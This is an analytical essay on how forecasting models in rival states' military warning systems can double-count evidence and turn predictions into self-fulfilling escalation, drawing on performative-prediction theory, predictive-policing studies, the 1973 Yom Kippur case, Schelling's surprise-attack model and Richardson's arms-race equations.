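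Training data may not reveal the problem either. Suppose A is on alert on 1% of peaceful days, and a peaceful B is on alert on 80% of the days when A is and 10% of the others. B is then on alert on 10.7% of all peaceful days. A model that learns only this average will give B's alert a ratio of 8.4, almost the same as the naive 9. Even a model that records A's status would have little to learn from, because ten years of daily records would include only about 37 peaceful days with A on alert, and many of these might belong to the same few crises.

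A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it is used on. Here, A itself causes the shift by going on alert. The model may have been accurate for years, and tests on peacetime data would not reveal that its ratio for B's alert had just become wrong.

Fusing reports, or combining them into one estimate, can also hide their common origin. B's sensors might separately detect A's returning crews, its empty hangars and the new aircraft at other airfields, all of which follow from one order. If B's system gave each a ratio of 9 and treated them as independent, that single order would raise B's estimate from 1% to 88%.

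*Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that exact correction requires a record of where each piece of information came from. When engineers do not know how much information two position estimates share, they often use covariance intersection, which avoids overconfidence by assuming that the estimates may share much of it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends this method as a safe default, but it also discards some genuine evidence, which is a disadvantage in a system meant to warn of an attack.

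Language models make the origin of reports harder to trace, because they can rewrite one report in many forms. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that it is not possible in general to tell from the content of reports whether they agree because someone copied or because separate observers saw the same thing. Bara also had language-model agents extract evidence from invented documents. A naive calculation from one report gave a range that contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports based on the same evidence, this fell to 26%.

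Filtering out reports that look alike did not solve the problem. In Bara's test, changing how the reports presented their evidence altered the filter's average count of separate sources by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the real number of sources altered it by only 0.04. Labels saying where evidence came from help only if they are true. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claim about the source of evidence changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing in the text authenticated the claim.

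Even when relayed evidence is correctly labeled, it may still shift a system's estimate. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small language models invented reports and told them which ones only relayed earlier evidence. After ordinary training on the task, the models' estimates still shifted by about one unit of log-odds over eight relays. An upward shift of that size would raise A's estimate from 2.9% to about 7.7%.

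Special training reduced the shift by about 90%. It also cut errors by 65% to 91% in a simulated feedback loop, where a model received more relayed reports as it became more confident. When the starting probabilities and the sources' track records were outside the range used in training, the specially trained models still responded more accurately to new evidence than the ordinary models did, but their estimates were further from the correct probabilities. A crisis could well involve such unfamiliar probabilities, although these results come from small models and a simple artificial task.

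Telling a model to count each source only once can make its results worse. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction on four language models. In each problem, two sources made three reports each, and every report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if the reports are copies.

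When the errors were in fact independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which gave their answers a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies. The prompts stated how dependent the reports were, which an intelligence service would rarely know.

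A rule telling A to ignore B's alert would have the same weakness. If a peaceful B would respond 80% of the time, A would lose almost nothing by ignoring the alert. But if a peaceful B would respond only 20% of the time, the alert would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and A's estimate should rise to 12%, enough to justify its second alert.

### Would competent analysts make this mistake?

Analysts know that their own side's actions cause rivals to react, and professional staffs may already allow for this. A's analysts could reject the 21.4% estimate without knowing the 80% figure or calculating anything, if they knew about A's alert and judged that a peaceful B would respond to it at least a quarter of the time. The American software for predicting Chinese reactions, reported in 2021, suggests that at least some military planners take this problem seriously.

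Some theory supports the objection. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's review, concluded from a model of a single encounter that spirals between states seeking only security are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. *Cycles of Conflict*, an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), showed in a model that rational groups eventually conclude that a spiral probably began by mistake. They then learn little about the other side's nature from hostile acts, much as A learns little from B's alert once the alert's ratio is close to 1. But reaching this conclusion can take longer than a military crisis, which may last only days.

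Their later review is less reassuring. When each side is unsure what the other has seen, conflict between peaceful states can occur with substantial probability even if misperceptions are very rare. A faces this uncertainty when it doesn't know whether B has noticed A's alert.

Experiments also suggest that people often fail to make the correction. Bara cites a 2019 study by Enke and Zimmermann in which people systematically double counted information from a common source. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles analysed an experiment in which 36 students worked in pairs to judge which of two groups of circles had the larger average diameter. Each student saw their partner's previous answer before answering again. In 79% of 1,658 trials, a student's answer could have influenced the partner and then come back as apparent confirmation. In 21% of trials, this pattern occurred and at least one student changed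 their answer.

The students did not record their private impressions, so Krishnamurthy and Hoiles could not establish that double counting caused the changes. The 79% figure also results partly from the design, in which partners responded to each other repeatedly. Neither experiment tested intelligence analysts, who are trained and have colleagues to challenge them.

Analysts can correct only for actions they recognise as provocative. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that most Americans saw House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. An American analyst who shared the prevailing view would have had little reason to treat China's response as a reaction to anything unusual.

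The objection is most convincing for a staff that follows both sides' forces and sees each indicator separately. That staff can discount B's dispersal because it knows what A did the day before. To make the same correction, an analyst who sees only a score of 21.4% would have to know that the score was calculated using a ratio of 9 for B's alert, and that A's own alert had made that ratio wrong.

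## How a false forecast comes to look right, or comes true

When B goes on alert in response to A's alert, A's forecast seems to have been right, even though B has no plan to attack. A may then record its forecast as correct, which corrupts the data behind later forecasts but doesn't by itself make an attack more likely. Or B may become frightened enough to consider attacking, and then the forecast can come true.

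### How the record goes wrong

In the running example, A goes on alert 1,020 times. B is preparing an attack in only 30 of those cases, but goes on alert in 819. If A's staff count a forecast as correct whenever B goes on alert soon afterwards, A's forecasts will seem right 80% of the time. If A had never gone on alert, B would have done so in 126 of those cases, and the same scoring would have given 12%.

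Experienced analysts would probably not mistake an alert for an attack, but the error could enter more easily through training data. Because there are so few wars to learn from, engineers might train a model to forecast something more common, such as B's alerts, and use those alerts as a proxy for preparations to attack. There appears to be no public information on whether any military does this.

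Suppose A does, and goes on alert whenever its model estimates at least a 50% chance that B will go on alert. If the model's initial estimate for the airbase reading is 12%, A stays off alert. B then goes on alert after about 12% of such readings, so retraining leaves the estimate unchanged. If the initial estimate is 80%, A goes on alert every time, B follows about 80% of the time, and retraining again changes nothing. Either model would match the records collected while A used it, so A could use one for years without discovering that the other would have fit just as well.

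### Performative prediction

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when people or systems act on it and their actions change the thing it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any influential economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon replied in 1954 that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after people have reacted to it.

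Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into the theory of machine learning. One of their examples is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Standard theory assumes that the model has no effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model in use. Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on an observation Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

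θ* minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z from D(θ*)

In other words, no other settings would do better on the data that θ* has helped to produce, so retraining returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model's settings change, γ how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β how strongly the slope of the error depends on the data and the settings. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

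The condition is simpler for a model that produces one probability and aims to minimise its squared error. β and γ are then equal, so ε must be less than 1, meaning that raising the forecast by one percentage point must change the actual frequency by less than one point. Suppose B goes on alert in 10% of weeks, plus half of whatever probability A's model gives. If the model starts by forecasting 60%, B goes on alert in 40% of weeks. Retraining lowers the forecast to 40%, which reduces the frequency to 30%, and further rounds reduce it to 25%, 22.5% and eventually 20%. The final forecast exactly matches how often B goes on alert, but half of those alerts would not have happened without the model.

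Military alerts may not meet this condition, because they come in steps, and a tiny rise in an estimate can take it over a threshold and cause a large change in behaviour. This is why the earlier example had two stable models, at 12% and 80%. The 12% model would be more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.11 against 0.16, but retraining the 80% model would never produce it.

A forecast can also defeat itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues give an artificial example in which an event is certain if the forecast is below 50% and impossible otherwise. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between 0% and 100% and never settles.

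A later review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also called *Performative Prediction*, compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data users see do not contradict the model. It says a model can become accurate by learning how the world works or because its use steers the world towards what it predicts. Comparing past forecasts with outcomes cannot distinguish the two. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) argues that medicine has the same problem. If doctors withheld a treatment from patients whom a model expected to die, some of the resulting deaths would appear to confirm the model's predictions.

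*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) examines what happens when predictions affect the cases a model learns from, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the predictions misleadingly come true in the observed cases while the opposite happens in the wider population. For A, the observed cases would be the few crises in its records, and the population would include crises it has yet to face. The paper also proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

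These results are theoretical and fit a military rivalry imperfectly. The basic theory assumes that using the same forecasting model again will always produce the same data, but B will remember how A behaved in the last crisis. Crises are also rare, so A would have few chances to retrain on them. The results are more relevant to routine peacetime alerts, which are more frequent.

### What predictive policing shows

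Researchers have studied this kind of feedback most closely in software used to decide where police patrol. The department sends officers where the software predicts crime, and the crimes they discover become data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and the urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

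If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value, not reliably at half, and the likely range of that value depends only on how many balls of each colour were there at the start. Unequal rates produce a more extreme result: if an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, draws from the urn eventually send the officer to the second one virtually every day.

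Ensign and colleagues then ran simulations with police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. They paired the area with the most recorded incidents first with the second-highest area, then with one chosen at random. Based on the drug-use estimates, it should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first pairing and 61.0% in the second, but in both the urn ended up sending every patrol there. Adding crimes that residents reported, which do not depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The researchers also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial program. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares.

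Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area and 10% in the other, the department keeps 10% of the crimes they find in the first and 90% of those they find in the second. With equal crime rates, both areas then contribute the same number of records on average, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this brought the urn close to the correct shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them. But Ensign and colleagues assumed that discovered and reported crimes both reflect the true rates, and warn that the correction may fail otherwise.

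A later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when software chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. The racial breakdown of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after the software has been used for a long time, which is where runaway feedback would appear.

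In 300-day simulations of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found that hot-spot policing had feedback problems similar to those of predictive software. This older method uses only simple statistics to send officers to areas with many recorded crimes. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate in the short term, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias led to too many patrols in white neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies. These results suggest that feedback can distort simple methods as well as complex ones, and that the direction of the bias depends on local data. The evidence for the runaway effect still comes mainly from simulations.

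Researchers also disagree about what causes false hot spots. Semsar and colleagues describe a study by Akpinar and others, who blamed the data, because victims in some districts report fewer crimes. Chapman and others blamed the theories built into the software. But when Chapman's group removed feedback from a simulation with randomly distributed crime, no false hot spots formed, which suggests that feedback was at least part of the cause.

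The analogy with A and B has limits because the urn model has only one predictor. Patrols in it affect which crimes the police record, but not how many crimes people commit. B really does go on alert because of A, and B has a forecasting system of its own. (*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to several predictors.)

Ensign's correction would also be hard to copy, because it relies on officers sometimes visiting both neighbourhoods. If A goes on alert after every suspicious reading, it has no records of what B does after such a reading when A does not go on alert. Discarding or reweighting A's other records could not supply the missing ones.

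### False alarm or successful deterrence?

The record is even harder to interpret when A goes on alert and no attack follows. The forecast may have been wrong, or the alert may have persuaded B not to attack. Some forecasts are useful because people act to prevent the predicted outcome, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes about medical predictions.

Suppose A's alerts deter 20 of the 30 attacks B prepares. A's records then show 10 attacks after 1,020 readings. A model that treats the other 1,010 cases as false alarms will lower its estimate from 2.9% to 1.0%, below A's 2% threshold for the first alert. A stops going on alert, 30 attacks follow the next 1,020 readings, and the estimate rises again. This is a milder version of the alternating forecast in Perdomo and colleagues' example.

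The opposite mistake is to count every peaceful outcome as successful deterrence. In these figures, that would be right in only 20 of the 1,010 cases, or about 2%. It would also make the forecasts impossible to disprove, because A would take an attack as proof that the warning was correct and no attack as proof that the alert worked.

Israel faced this problem in 1973. Reports that spring indicated Egypt planned to attack in mid-May to regain the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Defence minister Moshe Dayan and chief of staff David Elazar began preparing the army for war, but Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, doubted that war was coming. Egypt did not attack in May, so Zeira appeared to have been right.

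Israeli intelligence relied on what Israelis later called the "conception", which Shalom (2024) describes as the belief that Egypt knew it was militarily weaker and would not start a war it could not win. The peaceful spring strengthened this belief. A paper from the BESA Center (2020), an Israeli research institute, argues that the prediction of a peaceful spring was correct but the explanation was wrong, because Egypt and Syria had intended to attack and were stopped by Soviet pressure, not fear of Israel's army. When signs of war returned in September, military intelligence dismissed them as false alarms.

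Historians disagree about what Israel did in the spring. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, based on official protocols, argues that Israel's steps concerned the medium and long term. It also argues that the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, not because of the war warning. If so, the call-up is poor evidence either that Israel overreacted or that it deterred an attack.

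The same article says the conception had already begun to fail by then. One assumption behind the conception was that Egypt would not attack until it could strike inside Israel, and that condition was met when Libyan and Iraqi aircraft arrived in Egypt in April. JNS's *Golda Meir, the civilian who exposed Israel's lack of preparedness* says that in September military intelligence still gave the Arabs' doubts about their air power as the main reason there was no war. The peaceful outcome in May may have helped keep an outdated theory in use.

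On 5 October, military intelligence circulated a long list of warning signs but still judged war unlikely. The country's leaders did not know that five of the six senior intelligence analysts for Egypt and Syria considered war certain or highly likely. Elazar nevertheless put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line that day, as Even (2019) recounts in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

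The misreading of May was probably only one cause of the surprise. Mosaic's *Surprise Was Indeed the Key Element of the Yom Kippur War* (2023), a reply to an essay by Michael Doran that gave surprise less importance, emphasises the work attackers put into deception. The clarity of the available warnings is also disputed. King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Prime Minister Golda Meir before the war, and Brookings' *Enigma* reports that what he told her is still controversial.

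This is an observed case, but it involved human analysts, and the error made them less alert. It is evidence that an ambiguous outcome can mislead an intelligence service, but not that an upward spiral will follow. Someone would have to label such cases to train software on them, and historians with access to archives still disagree about how to label May 1973.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

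A bad record distorts A's view of the danger, but the danger itself grows if B comes to believe that A is about to attack and therefore considers striking first (pre-emption).

The classic account is *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling for the think tank RAND, later included in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. Schelling wanted to know whether such small fears could build on each other between two rational players until they caused an attack neither wanted.

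In his model, peace is worth 1 to each player and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Each player also has a fixed probability, known to both, of attacking against its own interests, perhaps through irrationality or a mistake. If this probability is 20% for each, holding back is worth 0.64 on average as long as the other player also means to hold back, while attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. At 80%, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

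With these values the tipping point is 50%. Players below it accept the risk of an accidental attack but don't add to it, while players above it attack for certain. Both sides attack even if only one player is above the tipping point, because the other will strike in self-defence and the first, knowing this, will strike too. Schelling concluded that the risk either leaves the decision unchanged or makes both sides attack, so the probabilities don't gradually multiply in the way the image of a spiral suggests.

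In *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström found that fear can spread much further when each side is uncertain about the other's preferences. In their model, two leaders choose at the same time between an aggressive and a peaceful action. Each knows its own cost of aggression but not the other's. Suppose that a leader gains 10, before subtracting that cost, by being aggressive towards a peaceful rival, and loses 100 by being peaceful towards an aggressive one. Suppose also that each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 90.

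Leaders with a cost below 10, who make up 11% of all possible leaders, are aggressive whatever they expect the other to do. An 11% chance of facing one of them makes aggression the better choice for anyone with a cost below 20. That raises the chance of facing an aggressive rival to 22%, which makes aggression the better choice for leaders with costs up to 30. The process continues until every leader chooses aggression, although 89% of them would have preferred peace if their rival was peaceful too.

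If costs range from 0 to 180 instead, the same reasoning stops early. About 6% of leaders are aggressive regardless, and fear of them brings the total to only 11%, because 44% of leaders now have costs above 100 and would stay peaceful even if they were sure the other side would be aggressive. Nobody has measured these costs for real governments, so the model can explain how fear could spread, but not how often it does.

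An earlier paper, *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), explains why Andrew Kydd reached a more optimistic conclusion about spirals. In his 1997 model, states are either greedy or only want security. When greedy states are rare, the others have no reason to arm, because there are no borderline states through which fear could spread. Which conclusion holds therefore depends on whether many governments prefer peace but would give it up over a small suspicion.

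The 2004 paper also shows that if committed aggressors are rare enough, talk alone can reduce the probability of an arms race from 100% to almost zero. But Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot solve a problem caused by an imperfect warning system, which is how A and B's trouble began. Talk is also useless if the advantage of striking first is so large that a government would attack even a rival it expected to remain peaceful.

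Baliga and Sjöström give July 1914 as a historical example of fear leading to war. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. When Russia mobilised, Germany attacked France, despite Russian assurances that the mobilisation was not aimed at Germany. They acknowledge that such explanations rest on subjective readings of history.

### When striking first looks better

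In the naive version of the running example, B mistakenly estimates a 45% chance that A is preparing an attack. Suppose B would lose 40 by striking first, 100 if A struck first, and nothing if neither side attacked. By the cost-loss rule, striking first looks better when the probability that A will attack exceeds 40/100, or 40%.

At 45%, waiting has an expected loss of 45, so B strikes. A had no plan to attack, and B's estimate would have stayed below 10% in either corrected calculation.

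A's records would now show that its system forecast an attack and that an attack came. An investigator without access to B's records might well conclude that A's system had been right from the start.

On the same figures, A has no reason to strike, because its own estimate is only 21.4%. But if A learned that B's estimate was 45%, it would have to conclude that B was about to attack, and striking first would become the better choice for A too. Schelling described this chain of reasoning, but here a calculation error starts it.

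The example leaves out a great deal. B can only strike or wait, while a real government could look for more evidence, contact A, or protect its forces and decide later. B also treats a 45% chance that A is preparing an attack as a 45% chance that A will carry it out, although governments sometimes prepare attacks and then call them off. The example ignores the reaction of allies and a leader's reluctance to start a war.

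The most important omission is retaliation. The loss of 40 assumes that B's strike would destroy most of the forces A could use to hit back. If A's forces could survive, B would lose almost as much by striking first as by waiting. If striking first meant a loss of 95 instead of 40, it would make sense only if B were more than 95% sure of an attack. If the loss were 100 either way, striking first would not make sense even if B were certain of an attack. In Schelling's model, too, the tipping point rises from 50% to 100% as the advantage of surprise shrinks to nothing.

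This is the main argument for keeping nuclear weapons where an enemy cannot easily destroy them, such as underground silos or submarines. Schelling noted that it can reverse the usual case for disarmament. Suppose both sides have the same number of missiles, and each missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of the enemy's. With 20 missiles each, about 10 would survive a first strike, and with 200 each, about 100 would. If a side needs 50 survivors to retaliate effectively, the larger forces are safer.

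The argument is strong for nuclear war between states with secure forces, and it is probably the best reason to doubt that a mistaken estimate alone would start such a war. It is weaker if a government doubts that its forces are secure. Some Chinese researchers, for example, warn that American AI could help find China's missiles. The argument also applies less clearly to a limited conventional attack on airfields or satellites, because B might not expect nuclear retaliation.

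Some precautions raise B's estimate of the probability of an attack but also give B less to gain by striking first. For example, when A moves its aircraft to other airfields, they become harder to destroy. If B's loss from striking first rose from 40 to 50 as a result, its threshold would rise to 50%, and its mistaken estimate of 45% would no longer justify an attack.

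## When the exchange settles and when it runs away

A and B's alerts escalated almost to war when both systems used the wrong likelihood ratio, but barely escalated when A corrected its own. Engineers distinguish such cases by loop gain, the size of a change after one full trip round the loop divided by its original size. A change dies out if the loop gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

### Loop gain

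To keep the arithmetic simple, measure readiness by the number of aircraft on alert. Each side keeps some aircraft on alert whatever its rival does, which is its baseline, and adds more in proportion to the rival's total:

A's readiness = A's baseline + p × B's readiness

B's readiness = B's baseline + q × A's readiness

Let p be 0.5 and q be 0.8, and let a false forecast lead A to put 100 more aircraft on alert. B responds with 80. A responds to those 80 with 40 more, B responds with 32, and A adds another 16. One trip round the loop has turned 100 aircraft into 40, so the loop gain G is 0.4, which is p × q. Each further trip multiplies A's latest addition by 0.4 again, and A's total increase is

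100 × (1 + G + G² + G³ + …)

If G is below 1, the additions shrink towards zero and the sum in brackets has a finite value, S. Everything after the first term is G times the whole sum, so S = 1 + G × S, which gives S = 1 / (1 − G). With G at 0.4, S is 1.67. A ends up with 167 more aircraft on alert and B with 133 more. If A then learns that the forecast was wrong and stands down the original 100, both sides stand down the rest in the same way.

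With multiples of 1 and 1.1, the loop gain is 1.1. Each of A's additions is 10% larger than the last (100 aircraft, then 110, 121 and 133), so the two sides never settle at any level.

Because only the product of the two sides' multiples determines whether the loop settles, A can sometimes steady it without B's help. If B puts two aircraft on alert for every one of A's, the loop still settles as long as A's multiple is below 0.5.

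A loop with a gain below 1 settles by itself, but it can still do more harm than a runaway loop that somebody stops early. A gain of 0.9 eventually multiplies the original change by 10, while a gain of 1.1 has multiplied it by only 7.7 after five rounds.

We can also calculate a loop gain for the running example, which uses probabilities. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so it is convenient to measure changes on a logarithmic scale. The busy airbase multiplied A's odds by 3. A's alert then led to an alert by B, for which A's naive system multiplied the odds by 9. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the second change was twice the first on the logarithmic scale, giving a loop gain of 2. With the corrected ratio of 1.125 in place of 9, the loop gain was about 0.11. B did the same thing in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how A interpreted B's alert.

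### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who died in 1953 (and not the Richardson who derived the cost-loss rule above), proposed a similar model for arms races. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give his equations as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons holds it back. The constants g and h represent hostility that doesn't depend on weapons.

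The arms race stops when both rates of change are zero. The first equation then becomes x = (k/a)y + g/a, and the second becomes y = (l/b)x + h/b. These have the same form as the two readiness equations, with k/a and l/b as the multiples. The equilibrium is stable if ab > kl, or equivalently if (k/a)(l/b) < 1.

Faria and Martynyuk interpret this to mean that economic self-restraint must outweigh mutual fear. A frightened country can have a small multiple if its forces are expensive enough to maintain. By the same logic, anything that makes high readiness cheaper to sustain raises the loop gain, even if neither side becomes more afraid.

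Richardson tested his model on military spending from before the First World War. He combined the budgets of France and Russia with those of Germany and Austria-Hungary for 1909 to 1913, and found that the yearly increase in the total rose almost in a straight line with the total itself, as his equations imply. But five years of budgets give only four yearly increases, and many other models would fit four points.

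Later attempts to fit the equations to other rivalries, including the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, have had mixed results. Fitting them is difficult because two countries' budgets can rise together through inflation or economic growth, without either country reacting to the other, and because a change of government can alter the constants. Even a good fit would describe budget decisions, which take a year. Military alerts can change within hours, and there appear to be no public estimates of the multiples for them.

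### Thresholds, ceilings and slow stand-downs

Alerts come in steps, so halving a change doesn't halve the response as it would in a linear model. If the airbase reading had carried a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3, A's estimate would have stayed just below its 2% threshold, A would have done nothing, and the loop gain would have been 0. A reading with a ratio of 10 would have led to the same first alert as the actual reading, and B's response would have come back as 9, for a gain slightly below 1. Of the three, only the actual reading, which was moderately misleading, grows over one round.

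The exchange of alerts also has a limit, because neither side has a third level to order. In the naive calculation, A's estimate had reached 21.4% and B's 45% when B ordered its second alert. If B did not attack at that point and A's system multiplied its odds by 9 once more, A's estimate would rise to 71%. The alerts would then stop, but both estimates would already be above the 40% at which striking first looked better in the earlier figures.

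Governments may also raise an alert quickly and lower it slowly, since standing down too early could be disastrous. Small disturbances can then accumulate even in a loop that settles. Suppose each false reading adds 1.67 units of readiness in total, as in the first example, and only half of any increase has worn off when the next one arrives. Readiness will peak at 1.67 after the first reading, 2.5 after the second and 2.9 after the third, and later peaks will level off at about 3.3.

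Fatigue works in the opposite direction. In Richardson's equations, a given level of armament imposes the same burden on the first day as on the thirtieth. In reality the burden grows as crews and aircraft wear out, so each side's multiple may fall. This could end a standoff that has lasted weeks, but it would probably come too late to matter in a two-day crisis.

### Delay and speed

Richardson's equations assume that each country reacts at once. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay τ, so that both countries respond to the situation as it was some time earlier. They prove that in a simple version of this model, an equilibrium that meets the condition ab > kl is stable only if

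τ < π / (4D) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)]

where D is ab − kl. For multiples of 0.5 and 0.8, let a and b both be 1 per day, which means that each country would shed about 63% of any surplus readiness in a day if there were no delay and no threat. D is then 0.6, and the longest delay consistent with stability is about 0.96 days, or 23 hours. With a longer delay, each side keeps adding forces in response to an outdated picture, overshoots, and then cuts too far for the same reason. The swings get larger even though the loop gain is only 0.4. A 1978 paper by Hill had put the longest safe delay three times too high, according to Faria and Martynyuk.

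Once the swings begin, the outcome depends on how hostility grows when arsenals are large. If it grows more slowly, perhaps because people tire of it, the countries may go through repeated cycles of build-up and relaxation. If it grows faster, a small disturbance can set off a runaway arms race. Faria and Martynyuk offer this as a possible political interpretation of their mathematics, not as a finding about real crises.

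Their conclusion that beyond a certain reaction time "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it" is too strong as a general claim, because their model delays each country's restraint as well as its reaction to the rival. If each government instead sees its own forces and costs immediately and only its information about the rival is late, ab > kl guarantees stability however long the delay is, because a late reaction is still no larger than a prompt one. Whether slow intelligence is dangerous therefore depends partly on how well a government keeps track of its own forces.

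Faster reactions allow more rounds during the same crisis. The table shows how large A's latest addition would be after 12 hours, as a multiple of the original change, if nothing stopped the loop.

| Time for one round | Rounds in 12 hours | Loop gain 1.1 | Loop gain 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72 | 956 | 0.0005 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| 6 hours | 2 | 1.2 | 0.81 |

Whether a loop grows depends on its gain, not its speed. Speed makes a growing loop more dangerous, because leaders have less time to notice and intervene, but it also makes a shrinking loop settle sooner. Gains of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to similar results after two rounds but very different ones after 72.

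Real air forces could not act as the 10-minute row describes. Crews have to reach their bases, and ground staff have to fuel, arm and move the aircraft, which takes hours. An original alert of 100 aircraft would also have to lead to more than 95,000 additional aircraft, far more than any air force owns. B's satellites may not pass over A's airfields every 10 minutes either. For aircraft, two or three rounds in 12 hours is more realistic, and people would be able to discuss each one.

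Cyber defences might come closer to the fast case. Software can block traffic, cut connections or scan an intruder's network within seconds, and can repeat the action with little effort. But most defensive steps in a network, such as blocking an address, would not look like an attack to the other side. The loop continues only if the rival can detect the responses and finds them threatening, as with the defensive intrusions that Buchanan describes. If each of those requires an official's approval, the round trip will again take hours or days. Radar and radio activity probably lie between the two cases, because operators can switch transmitters on in minutes and the rival can pick up the signals almost immediately. These are inferences from how the equipment works. There seems to be no public measurement of a round trip between two rivals' military systems.

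### Two forecasting systems that keep retraining

Loop gain also helps explain what happens over months or years, as each side retrains its model on data that the other side's model has influenced. The theory of performative prediction described earlier has one model and a world that reacts to it. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several competing models. One example is navigation apps that all forecast travel times, while drivers' responses to the apps' recommendations change those times.

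In their framework, a set of models is stable if none of the players would change its model after seeing the data that all the models together produce. In the symbols used earlier for a single model, with a separate ε and β for each player, their condition for two players is

ρ = √[(ε₁β₁/γ)² + (ε₂β₂/γ)²] < 1

If the condition holds, exactly one stable set of models exists, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. Otherwise, there may be no stable set.

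Suppose A and B each have a model that forecasts how often the other will go on alert. B's chance of going on alert in any week is 10% plus half the probability its model gives for an alert by A. A's chance is 10% plus 0.8 times the probability its model gives for an alert by B. If both models minimise squared error, ρ is √(0.5² + 0.8²), or 0.94, so repeated retraining converges. A's model ends up forecasting that B will go on alert in 25% of weeks, and B's model forecasts 30% for A. Both forecasts are correct, but 60% of B's alerts and two-thirds of A's happen only because of the forecasts.

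The condition is stricter than necessary here. If both multiples were 0.8, ρ would be 1.13 and the guarantee would no longer apply, but the loop gain would be only 0.64 and the two forecasts would still settle, at 50% each. A ρ above 1 is therefore a reason to check for instability, not proof of it.

Narang and colleagues make several assumptions that fit a military rivalry badly. They assume that the players know the settings of each other's models because the players' decisions are in effect public, but A and B keep their decisions secret. This is the less serious problem, because in the simplest version of the setup each player can retrain using only its own data. The more serious one is that they assume the data changes only in proportion to changes in the models. An alert threshold breaks this assumption, just as it broke the guarantee for a single model.

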